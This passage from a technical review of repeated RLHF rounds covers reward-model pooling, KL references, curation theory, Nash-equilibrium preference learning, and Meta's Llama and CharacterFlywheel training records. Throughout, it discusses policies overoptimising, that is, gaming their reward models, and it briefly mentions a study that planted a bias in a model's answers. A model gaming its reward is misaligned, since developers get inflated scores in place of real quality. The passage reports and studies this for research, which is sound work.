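This is an imperfect guide to repeated rounds for two reasons. First, all the answers came from one fixed model, whereas a new round uses answers from a better policy, which could raise the gains above the curve. Second, the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, whereas the algorithm that Wolf and colleagues describe collects new answers to the same prompts. Separately, a plain logarithm fitted some of the results about as well as the square root of a logarithm, though gains shrink under both.

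Besides adding data, old comparisons may help the reward model score a policy that restarts from the SFT model. Such a policy first writes answers like the SFT model's and only later writes the kind that the newest comparisons cover, so the reward model has to score both.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, found signs of this with a policy and a reward model of 8 billion parameters each. They had no new human judgements. They took one set of training pairs from the original policy and used the original reward model to choose the winners. For the other set, they assumed that the updated policy's answer was better than its predecessor's. Training the reward model on both sets gave a better policy than training on either alone. With only the older pairs, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 lower on Arena-Hard than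 with both sets. With only the newer pairs, the policy lost less, but the reward model got slightly worse on a standard test. The researchers suspect that the older pairs stop the reward model from forgetting what it knew. Meta also found forgetting between versions of its Llama 2 policies.

### When averaging reward models helps

A developer can also carry information forward by keeping the old reward models. Suppose the policy has learned to write overlong answers, and the fourth round's comparisons are the first to include many of them. The fourth reward model gives such an answer 2 points, while the three older ones, which were not trained on answers that long, each give it 6. If the developer averages the four scores, the answer gets 5, so the policy still earns a high score for a fault that the newest model penalizes. Using the lowest score instead would give the answer 2 points.

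This example suggests why averaging the scores added little with the 70-million-parameter reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had already warned that an average offers no protection when some models in the group overrate an answer. Taking the minimum score protects against this as long as one model rates the answer correctly. But it also penalises a good answer that any one model underrates, and it requires scores on a common scale, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between a single model's scores.

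*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported better results from groups of reward models in a single round. It tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which were the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, best-of-$n$ sampling against the average still overoptimised, while the other two rules prevented it. Under PPO, those two rules stopped overoptimisation with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

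Those five models were all trained on the same answers, so their scores differed mostly where the data allowed chance variation. Reward models from different rounds also differ in their scores because each was trained on answers from a different policy. An older model's high score for a new kind of answer may be out of date. This could explain why Wolf and colleagues did not get the same benefit from their 70-million-parameter models.

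With 160-million-parameter reward models, the average and the minimum both performed much better, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling. Wolf and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A larger reward model probably makes fewer errors on answers it has not seen, so the older models distort the average less and give fewer good answers a wrongly low minimum score. The trend matters to developers because their reward models have billions of parameters, but two sizes are too few to show whether it continues.

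The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Averaging or taking the minimum of the scores means running every round's reward model on every answer during policy training. Averaging the models' weights avoids this by producing a single model of the original size. Its results were close to those of averaging the scores, apart from some differences at middle distances. Pooling adds no compute to policy training, but the reward model takes longer to train with each round.

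### Why continuing from the last policy failed

Restarting from the SFT model discards the trained policy, including any bad behavior it learned. Much of what earlier rounds found remains in the comparisons, though, and a new policy can learn it again from the reward model.

Wolf and colleagues compared the starting points using an equal sample of comparisons from every round. The policy improved each round when it restarted from the SFT model. When it continued from the last policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety after long uninterrupted training.

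Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy writes. Suppose the SFT model gives a short, clear answer about bread once in a hundred attempts, and an overoptimised policy gives it once in ten million. The next reward model may score that answer correctly, but the policy will almost never produce it, so training will almost never reinforce it. If nearly all the policy's answers are alike, they also get nearly the same score, which provides little information about how to change the policy. Restarting from the SFT model makes the clear answer appear once in a hundred attempts again.

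New comparisons have the same weakness, because an overoptimised policy tends to show the same fault in both answers of a pair, as in the example of the invented links.

The middle option, linear interpolation towards initialisation, mixes the weights of the last round's starting point with those of the policy that it became:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

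Here $\theta_{k-1}$ stands for the weights of the previous round's trained policy. Setting $\eta$ to 1 continues from that policy, and setting it to 0 returns to where the previous round began. On average the mixed policies improved from round to round, but the runs that had overoptimised most badly never recovered. Mixing worked better with larger reward models, perhaps because the policy overoptimised them less to begin with. Wolf and colleagues think mixing might match or outperform restarting if given more rounds.

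Restarting the policy each round limits how far it can move, because every round has the same 6,000 steps and must use some of them to repeat earlier progress. If each policy starts from its predecessor instead, the steps add up across rounds. If the penalty is also measured from each new starting point, the total distance can keep growing.

Continuing from the current policy can work. Shi and colleagues trained the second policy in each round from the first, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 38.4% to 54.1%. They used DPO at a low learning rate, updated the reward model in between, and kept only the saved version of each policy that scored best against its predecessor. The online procedure of Asghari and colleagues also continued from the current policy, and it updated the reward model after every 64 comparisons. In both cases the policy had less chance to move far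 from the outputs its reward model was trained on than did the policy trained for 6,000 steps of PPO with almost no penalty. The danger may therefore come from continuing with a policy that has already overoptimised, which a developer could avoid by stopping each round early enough.

### Why the gains shrank and some overoptimisation remained

For most of the options, gains shrank after about three rounds. With pooling, this is partly because each round adds proportionally less data. The second round doubles the total, the third increases it by half, and the fourth by a third. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold model's with each round, which left less to correct. The policy improves only when the new reward model would train it toward different behavior than the old one would.

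The two never matched completely, whichever options the researchers chose. Every round ends with a policy whose answers nobody has compared yet. A reward model of 70 million parameters may also be too small to reproduce the scores of one a hundred times its size, however much data it gets.

Average scores can hide errors on the few highest-scoring answers, which are the ones that training favours. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores from the two models, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round the distributions grew apart again at long distances, most rapidly in the first. But this measure records only how often each score occurs, not which answers received it, so two models could rank the answers in opposite orders and still have identical distributions. In the fourth round, reward models trained on the newest comparisons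 alone did well on the measure, but their policies had lower gold scores than the policies from reward models trained on pooled data.

### Larger models and other judges

The policy in this experiment was much smaller than any deployed assistant. Policy size may not matter much, since Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance. But reward model size changed the results in both experiments, so the rankings of the reward model combinations are the findings least likely to carry over to larger models.

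Two later studies used larger models, though neither repeated the full set of options. Shi and colleagues ran an extra round in which they restarted both the policy and the reward model from their base versions and trained them on data from the previous round's models. Both improved again, which fits the idea that training on this data can preserve progress after a restart. Their policy also finished ahead of one trained for three updates against a fixed reward model, by 54.1% to 47.2%. But it already led by 4.8 points after the first update, before its reward model had changed, so retraining the reward model cannot account for the whole difference. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds on a 7-billion-parameter policy, with pooled comparisons and a restart each time. A bias they had planted in the model's better answers faded only in the fifth round,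 when quality also improved more slowly.

Using the gold reward model as the judge is a more serious limitation. Like the simulated judge in the DeepMind experiment, it applies one fixed standard and would give high scores to any policy that exploited its quirks. It is also a neural network of the same general kind as the models that learn from it, and Gao and colleagues caution that this similarity could make the simulation misleading.

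Four rounds are also too few to show whether the process converges. Wolf and colleagues relate this question to a theorem about predictions that change what they predict. In the theorem's sense, a reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it produced would produce the same model. Repeated rounds are guaranteed to converge quickly to a stable model under three conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly, and they note that training with PPO does not generally meet this condition.

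The training objective shows why. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. If retraining changes the gap between two answers' scores by 0.001, the odds between them change by 2% when $\beta$ is 0.05, but by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.0001, as in this experiment. PPO stops well short of the exact solution, and a process that fails the theorem's condition may still settle, but the theorem does not guarantee this when the penalty is very small.

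## Where repeated rounds lead if the judges are consistent

How far a policy moves over many rounds depends partly on the reference model used in the KL penalty. A developer can keep the SFT model as the reference throughout, or replace it after each round with the policy just trained. The effect of this choice is easiest to see in an ideal case where every answer has a fixed true score, judges choose between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the reward model learns the scores without error.

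### The best policy for a given set of scores

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

As noted above, the exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing by the total $Z$ makes the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

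To check that no other policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. Any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

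Suppose the SFT model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 2. The multipliers are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so the products are 0.60, 0.49 and 0.27. Dividing by their total, 1.37, gives new probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The new policy still gives C, the best answer, only one time in five. A policy that always gave C would get an average reward of 2 instead of 0.76, but it would be 2.3 nats from the SFT model, for a penalty of 4.6.

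The size of the shift depends on how $\beta$ compares with the differences in score. The scores here span two points, so with $\beta$ at 2 no answer's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the same scores would multiply the odds of C over B by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. After just one round, the exact solution would give C almost every time, although real training stops well short of it.

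### Keeping the reference model or replacing it

If the developer keeps the SFT model as the reference, a second round with the same scores leads to the same policy. Further rounds can help only by improving the estimates of the scores. Suppose the first reward model had seen few examples of C and scored it 1 instead of 2. The first round would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13. After new comparisons corrected the score, the second round would give 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, and a third would change nothing. The exact solution depends only on the reference model and the scores, so starting training from the last policy instead of the SFT model doesn't change it.

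If each new policy becomes the next reference model, every round multiplies the probabilities again. After $t$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model. This is what a single round would produce with the penalty coefficient divided by $t$.

| Rounds completed | Fixed reference: A, B, C | Moving reference: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
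| 1 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |

With a moving reference, the probability of B rises for two rounds and then falls. B at first scores higher than the policy's typical answer, but scores lower once the policy often gives C. If another answer tied with C for the highest score, the policy would end up giving both, in the same ratio as the SFT model does.

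The penalty doesn't keep the policy close to the SFT model because it covers only the latest round's step. In the example, the KL divergences of the four separate steps total 0.27 nats, but the fourth policy is 1.06 nats from the SFT model. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so several short steps have a much smaller total than one long step covering the same change. The square roots of the divergences nearly add up, with a sum of 1.04 for the four steps and a value of 1.03 for the whole change. Gao and colleagues assumed that these square roots add when they predicted the gains from repeated rounds.

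Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They note that algorithms that use the last round's policy as the reference are in effect maximising the score without a penalty, because the accumulated updates eventually outweigh the original model. They therefore always measure distance from the SFT model.

A moving reference serves users better if the scores are right, since almost everyone gets C, but a fixed reference limits the damage if they are wrong. A developer who wants the model to move further from a fixed reference can lower $\beta$. In the exact solution, this has the same effect as moving the reference, and it makes it easier to see how weak the penalty has become.

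### Training only on the answers people pick

Some procedures update the reference model implicitly. In curation, people pick the outputs they like and the next model learns to imitate those outputs, with no reward model or KL penalty. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived the long-run result of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model writes $K$ answers to a prompt, and a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of the picked answers.

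When $K$ is very large, each round of curation multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales, so $t$ rounds give the same result as one round of penalised training with $\beta = 1/t$. A small $K$ makes the change in each round smaller, because picking one answer out of $K$ cannot multiply an answer's probability by more than $K$. With $K = 2$, the first round gives the three answers above probabilities of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16.

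Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round produces a minimum gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

The result is about $e^{r}$ rather than the score, but both are highest for the same answers. In the example, $e^{r}$ has an average of 2.15 and a variance of 3.64 under the SFT model, so the guaranteed gain with $K=2$ is 0.25, while the actual gain is 0.50.

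The variance matters because people's choices can improve the model only if the answers differ in quality. As better answers become more common, the variance falls, and so does the guaranteed gain. After enough rounds, the average of $e^{r}$ levels off near its maximum and the variance approaches zero, because the model produces almost no worse answers.

The maximum is the highest score among answers that the first model could already write. If a fourth answer scored 3 but the SFT model never produced it, no number of rounds would introduce it. The theorem guarantees only that differences in score disappear, so a hundred phrasings with exactly the same score would all remain. But even a very slight preference for one of them, repeated over enough rounds, would remove the others.

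Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with small images, not text. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, based on scores from an image classifier instead of human judges. When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model's output collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. Classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became more and more uneven, even though the score didn't specify a class. Consistent judging can therefore change the range of a model's output even when the judging criterion doesn't address that range.

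Adding reference data to every round stops the drift. Let $s$ be the share of picked answers in the training data, with the rest drawn from the reference model. Suppose no answer is currently more than $M$ times as likely as under the reference model. Picking can raise that ratio at most $K$-fold, so after the next round it is at most $(1-s) + sKM$. If $sK$ is less than 1, the ratio can never pass

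$$\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

and the logarithm of this number limits the KL divergence from the reference model, however many rounds follow. For people choosing between two answers, picked answers must make up less than half of the data. For four answers, they must make up less than a quarter. With $K=2$ and a third of the data picked, the limit is 0.69 nats, and the three-answer example settles at 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14. In the image experiment, when a third of the training data was picked and the rest was real images, the mix of classes stayed roughly even while the average score rose and then levelled off.

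These proofs assume that each model reproduces its training data's distribution perfectly. A language model that learns from a finite sample of chosen answers will also lose some rare ones by chance, so curation may reduce variety faster in practice than the theory predicts.

### What changes when the scores have to be learned

The discussion so far has assumed that the scores are known. Xiong and colleagues analysed the case where they are estimated from comparisons during the rounds. Their procedure pairs a main policy, which gives its best answers so far, with a second policy that explores. The open recipe of Dong and colleagues approximates this pairing. After each round, the developer refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected.

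The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula with one fixed true score for each answer.
- The score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, and only the weights are unknown.
- The developer can compute the exact best policy for any estimated score, and can find the exploring policy that the theory calls for.

Under these assumptions, and with high probability, at least one of the rounds produces a main policy whose penalised reward is within roughly $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The total number of comparisons is of the order of

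$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\epsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many comparisons, and so does doubling the number of features.

The constant $\gamma$ equals $1/(2 + e^{B} + e^{-B})$, where $B$ limits how large a score can be. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 increases the number of comparisons in the formula nearly 900-fold. When two scores are far apart, the judges' choice is predictable, so the comparison provides little information.

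The theorem rests on a counting argument. With $d$ features, only a limited number of rounds can produce comparisons that differ greatly from all the earlier data. If there are enough rounds, the existing comparisons must therefore predict the new ones well in at least one of them. In that round, the estimated scores are accurate wherever they matter, which is sufficient for a near-optimal policy by the identity for the exact solution.

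The counting argument does not show which round this is, and it may not be the last. So the procedure ends by testing every round's main policy on held-out data and keeping the best one. A developer who follows it should save each round's policy instead of overwriting it.

The theorem shows that repeated rounds can in principle find the best policy near a fixed reference, provided that a best policy exists and judges' choices reveal it. Its formula is not a forecast for a real language model, however. For a hundred features, the theorem's rule gives about 650 rounds, whereas Bai and colleagues updated their models for about five weeks. The features of a neural reward model also change during training, and developers can only approximate the exploring policy.

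Exploration is unnecessary if the comparisons collected beforehand already cover the differences between the best policy's answers and the SFT model's. In that case, the second policy can be the SFT model. Such coverage is hard to get with long answers. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two Gemma models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 2 billion. Comparisons of one model's answers would include almost nothing that the other was likely to write.

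### When majorities go round in a circle

A group of judges may have no consistent ranking even if each member does. Suppose three answers to the question about dense bread are a quick fix, a full explanation and a complete recipe, and the judges form three equal groups:

- One group likes the quick fix best, then the explanation, then the recipe.
- Another likes the explanation best, then the recipe, then the quick fix.
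- The remaining group likes the recipe best, then the quick fix, then the explanation.

Two-thirds of the judges prefer the quick fix to the explanation, two-thirds prefer the explanation to the recipe, and two-thirds prefer the recipe to the quick fix. No set of scores can represent these majorities, because each answer would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first.

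Suppose the policy starts by always giving the explanation, and in each round the developer trains it to give whichever answer beats its current one. Over three rounds it switches to the quick fix, then to the recipe, and then back to the explanation. Each new policy wins 67% of its comparisons with its predecessor, so a developer who compares only the latest two models sees a large improvement every time.

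The problem remains with a reward model, because its scores depend on which answers the judges have compared. While the policy mostly gives explanations, most comparisons are between an explanation and another answer. The quick fix wins two-thirds of its comparisons with the explanation and the recipe wins one-third, so the reward model scores the quick fix 0.69 above the explanation and the recipe 0.69 below it. Once the policy has moved to the quick fix, new comparisons by the same judges lead the reward model to score the recipe highest. If the data contained equal numbers of all three pairings, the three answers would get equal scores and the trained policy would match the reference model.

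Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models need relearning in every round partly because they depend on which policies wrote the answers they were trained on. They propose using a preference model instead, which takes two answers as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. With enough data, its estimates do not depend on which policies wrote the answers, so a developer can keep training the same model on new comparisons. The estimates can still depend on the policies when data is limited, because the model will be less accurate on pairs unlike those it has seen.

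### Aiming for a policy that nothing beats

If no single answer beats all the others, a developer can look for a mixture that no other policy beats. Munos and colleagues treat this as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the answer that people prefer. The goal is the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \text{ preferred to } \pi')$$

which does as well as possible against its most difficult opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Its win rate is at least 50% against every other policy. In the bread example, the equilibrium gives each of the three answers a third of the time. An opponent that always gives the quick fix ties with the quick fixes, wins two-thirds of its comparisons with explanations and one-third of those with recipes, for an average of exactly one-half.

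Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can represent a varied population better than the highest-scoring answer can. Their example has a similar cycle and three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of answers. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, training on a reward model without a penalty would produce a policy that always gives the same answer. If the first type became slightly more common than the other two, the policy would switch entirely to a different answer. The equilibrium policy instead gives two of the answers 35% of the time each and the third 30%, and a small change in the population changes these proportions only slightly.

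This argument applies only when preferences form a cycle. If 51% of people preferred one answer to each of the alternatives, the equilibrium without a penalty would give that answer every time, and the other 49% would never get the answer they preferred. Even in the bread example, each group receives its least favourite answer a third of the time. A policy that asked users what they wanted would serve all three groups better than any fixed mixture.

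Adding the KL penalty for both players leaves exactly one equilibrium, as Munos and colleagues prove. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \text{ preferred to } \pi^*)/\beta}$$

This solution has the same form as the one for consistent judges, except that the chance of beating the policy itself replaces the fixed score. The unknown policy appears on both sides of the equation, so a developer cannot calculate it in one step from the reference model and has to approach it through repeated updates. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same penalised game and calls its solution a quantal response equilibrium, the term used in economics.

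Munos and colleagues studied how to compute the equilibrium when the preference model is known. Ye and colleagues studied how to learn the preferences as well, using the same combination of a main policy and an exploring policy as Xiong and colleagues. Ye and colleagues assume that the true preferences belong to a finite set of candidates and that the developer can solve the game exactly for any candidate. Under these assumptions, after enough rounds, the main policy from at least one round is close to the equilibrium, though, as in the earlier theorem, that round need not be the last.

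They also ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, retraining the preference model on all the data each time and restarting the policy from the SFT model. They used a larger preference model in place of human judges. The final policy won 78% of its comparisons with a policy trained offline by a similar method, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.7%, against 9.4% for the offline policy. These figures are only for the final policy, so they support using fresh comparisons but do not show whether the policy was settling.

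### Whether the model settles or only its average

With some algorithms for finding an equilibrium, the current policy never settles. In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each new policy is the best reply to an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. In the bread example, the policy would still cycle from explanation to quick fix to recipe, staying with each for longer and longer, but the share of time spent on each answer would approach one-third. Researchers call this average convergence, because the mixture of all past policies approaches the equilibrium even though the latest policy does not.

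To benefit from average convergence, a developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each answer. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, rule this out because it would take too much storage and computing time. A developer who deploys only the newest model needs last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

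Munos and colleagues obtain it with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Its policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model, and each update also pulls it back towards the reference. After $T$ updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most

$$\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats after about 8,000 updates. These are training updates against a fixed preference model, not rounds of human comparisons. With a weaker penalty, the guaranteed convergence is much slower, because the penalty does less to stop the policy from cycling.

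Zhou and colleagues' algorithm approaches the penalised equilibrium faster by making a trial update in each round. It measures how each answer would do against the trial policy, then uses the results to update the original policy. Each round shrinks the remaining distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor. If the estimates of people's preferences are noisy, the policy stops getting closer at a distance that depends on the amount of noise.

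The constant factor grows with the number of possible answers, which limits how useful the theorem is for language models. With three answers and $\beta$ at 0.1, about 160 updates reduce the main term of the guarantee tenfold. With 10,000 answers, the same reduction takes about 460,000 updates, and a language model can produce far more than 10,000 answers to almost any prompt. The proof also assumes each answer has its own adjustable number, whereas changing one answer's probability in a neural network affects many others.

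In a test on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best policy trained this way won 77% of its comparisons with the reference model, against 73% for the best alternative. The judge was another Gemma model, trained on public preference data. The two strongest versions came from the fifth and eighth of ten passes through the data, so the final policy was not the best, even though the algorithm has a last-iterate guarantee.

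*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) brings the theory closer to neural networks by analysing policies that share parameters. It proves that a simple form of self-play converges in the last iterate with high probability, but also points to a possible instability. As a remedy, it proposes a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier games, each with an extra penalty for moving away from the most recent solution. The reference for that penalty moves from one game to the next, as in the three-answer example, but here the penalty is meant to damp the circling.

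*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach beyond text, developing a self-play method for image generators. It also describes an extension of the game from two policies to many.

### How common cycles are

Whether a developer needs any of this depends on how often real judges produce cycles, and these papers offer little evidence on that. Ye and colleagues suggest that reward models' accuracy of around 70% may mean the Bradley-Terry formula cannot capture people's preferences, but pairs of similarly good answers could explain that figure on their own, as with Bai and colleagues' reward models. Ye and colleagues also found that preference models beat reward models on a reasoning test (80.7% to 74.2% with a small base model, and 94.8% to 87.8% with a larger one), but not consistently on chat. Preference models see both answers at once, which may make errors easier to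 spot and would help even if judges were perfectly consistent.

Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behaviour by their simulated judge. One method did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly. This conflicts with giving each policy a single Bradley-Terry score, but the three can still be ranked without a cycle, since both methods beat the reference.

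Munos and colleagues compared fourteen summarising policies, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, and three of the policies formed a cycle. A conventionally trained policy beat one trained by self-play, which beat an averaged policy, which beat the conventional one. Each winner received about 51% of the verdicts, a margin small enough to be noise.

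## What developers' records show over many rounds

The simulations above used one unchanging judge, and the theorems assumed that people choose consistently. Developers use human judges in real rounds, but they also change the prompts, the training methods and sometimes the product between versions. Their records therefore show what happened more clearly than why. The longest published series of rounds come from Meta.

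### Fourteen weeks of comparisons for Llama 2

Meta collected human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in fourteen weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how strongly they preferred their choice. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last contained 249,356. Together the batches contained 1.4 million comparisons, more than half of them from the last four weeks.

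The researchers trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the first four, they used only rejection sampling and trained each new policy to imitate the answers that the best available reward model had selected. The reward model therefore curated the answers in place of people. For the fifth, they added PPO.

Up to V3, each policy learned only from its immediate predecessor's answers. V3 was better overall, but the researchers noticed from reading samples that it struggled more than earlier versions to write poems that rhyme. They then trained later policies on the best answers from all earlier versions as well. They report that this solved the problem and improved the model considerably, but they give no figures.

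A policy that learns by imitation can lose a skill this way because its examples lack it, even if nobody judges against the skill. Suppose few prompts ask for poems and rhyme adds little to the reward model's score. If the answers selected in each round contain 80% as many good rhymes as those from the previous round, about 51% remain after three rounds. Adding V1's answers to the examples restores the missing rhymes.

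The reward models generally became more accurate as each week's comparisons arrived, and their accuracy had not levelled off by the end. Annotators also reported more and more near-ties, because both answers now came from better models. The final helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 80.7% of choices that annotators rated "significantly better", 67.5% and 60.9% at the next two ratings down, and only 54.7% of those they rated "negligibly better" or were unsure about.

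These figures show how a growing share of near-ties can hide a reward model's progress. If the four ratings were equally common, the model's overall accuracy would be 66%. If near-ties made up 40% of the batch and the successively stronger ratings made up 30%, 20% and 10%, the same model's accuracy would be 62%. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model is still improving has to test it on a fixed set of comparisons or separate the results by rating.

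The policy's measured improvement depended on the judge. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2 above OpenAI's ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's lead was smaller, but the latest version's win rate was still above 60%. With human judges, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won 53% of those that weren't ties. The tests also used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

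The researchers also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public data, to check that their own reward model had not drifted from people's preferences. They saw no divergence and suspected that the repeated updates had helped prevent it, but they had no run without updates to compare against. They had also asked annotators to write harder prompts over the weeks, hired more annotators, and collected longer conversations.

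### Six rounds for Llama 3

Meta followed a similar plan for Llama 3 a year later, with six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each round, Meta collected new comparisons and example answers, and generated synthetic examples with the latest models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the newest ones to train the policy with DPO.

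By this point, models wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, partly because annotators cost more and can only help with problems they understand. The long-document examples were also mostly synthetic, because few people are willing to read very long documents closely. People wrote 2.4% of the fine-tuning examples in languages other than English.

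In the coding work, training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own answers did not help and sometimes made it worse, because those answers added no new information. The team then had a program run each answer and its tests, and gave the model any error messages so that it could try again. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. With this check in place, the team could repeat the process over several rounds, using each improved model to write the next set of examples.

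Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade coding answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only answers with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell because this removed too many of the hardest prompts, for which perfect answers were rare. The team recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

### Fifteen versions of a social chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents a much longer series. The model plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal is conversation that people want to continue, which has no answer key. Meta released fifteen versions between March 2024 and March 2025. It tested the first seven before the public launch and deployed the other eight to users.

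A typical cycle went as follows:

1. The team filtered recent conversations, from both users and internal testers, and sampled a varied set.
2. Annotators compared two possible replies and chose the more engaging one. Some read a finished conversation, while others talked to the character themselves.
3. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on all the comparisons so far.
4. A pool of models wrote several replies to each recent prompt, and the team kept the highest-scoring reply if it passed a threshold.
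5. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these replies and other data, applied a small amount of DPO, and trained the result with reinforcement learning against the reward model.
6. After offline tests, the new model usually served about 10% of users for a week while a similar group stayed on the current model.

The policy restarted from Llama 3.1 each round, and the reward model learned from pooled comparisons, the combination that did best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. The reference model for the KL penalty was a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints, so the policy could move further from the initial model than with a fixed reference, but less far than if the reference had been replaced outright.

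### Small steps before the launch

Before the launch, people compared each version with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They talked to both models at once and chose the reply they preferred at every turn. A program then picked one of the two replies at random to continue the conversation, so that neither model controlled its direction. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won.

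| | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 | V7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, against GPT-4o | 38.5 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| People, against the previous version | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
| Reward model, against the previous version | 53.6 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 56.5 |

GPT-4o serves as a fixed opponent, which matters because each policy in a series can beat the one before it even if the series cycles back to earlier policies. The Bradley-Terry formula also provides a way to check the two sets of human results against each other, because it implies that the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds of beating GPT-4o were 0.374/0.626, or 0.60, for V3 and 0.86 for V7, an increase by a factor of 1.44 over four steps. If the steps were equal, each would multiply the odds by 1.095, which corresponds to winning 52.3% of comparisons with the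 previous version.

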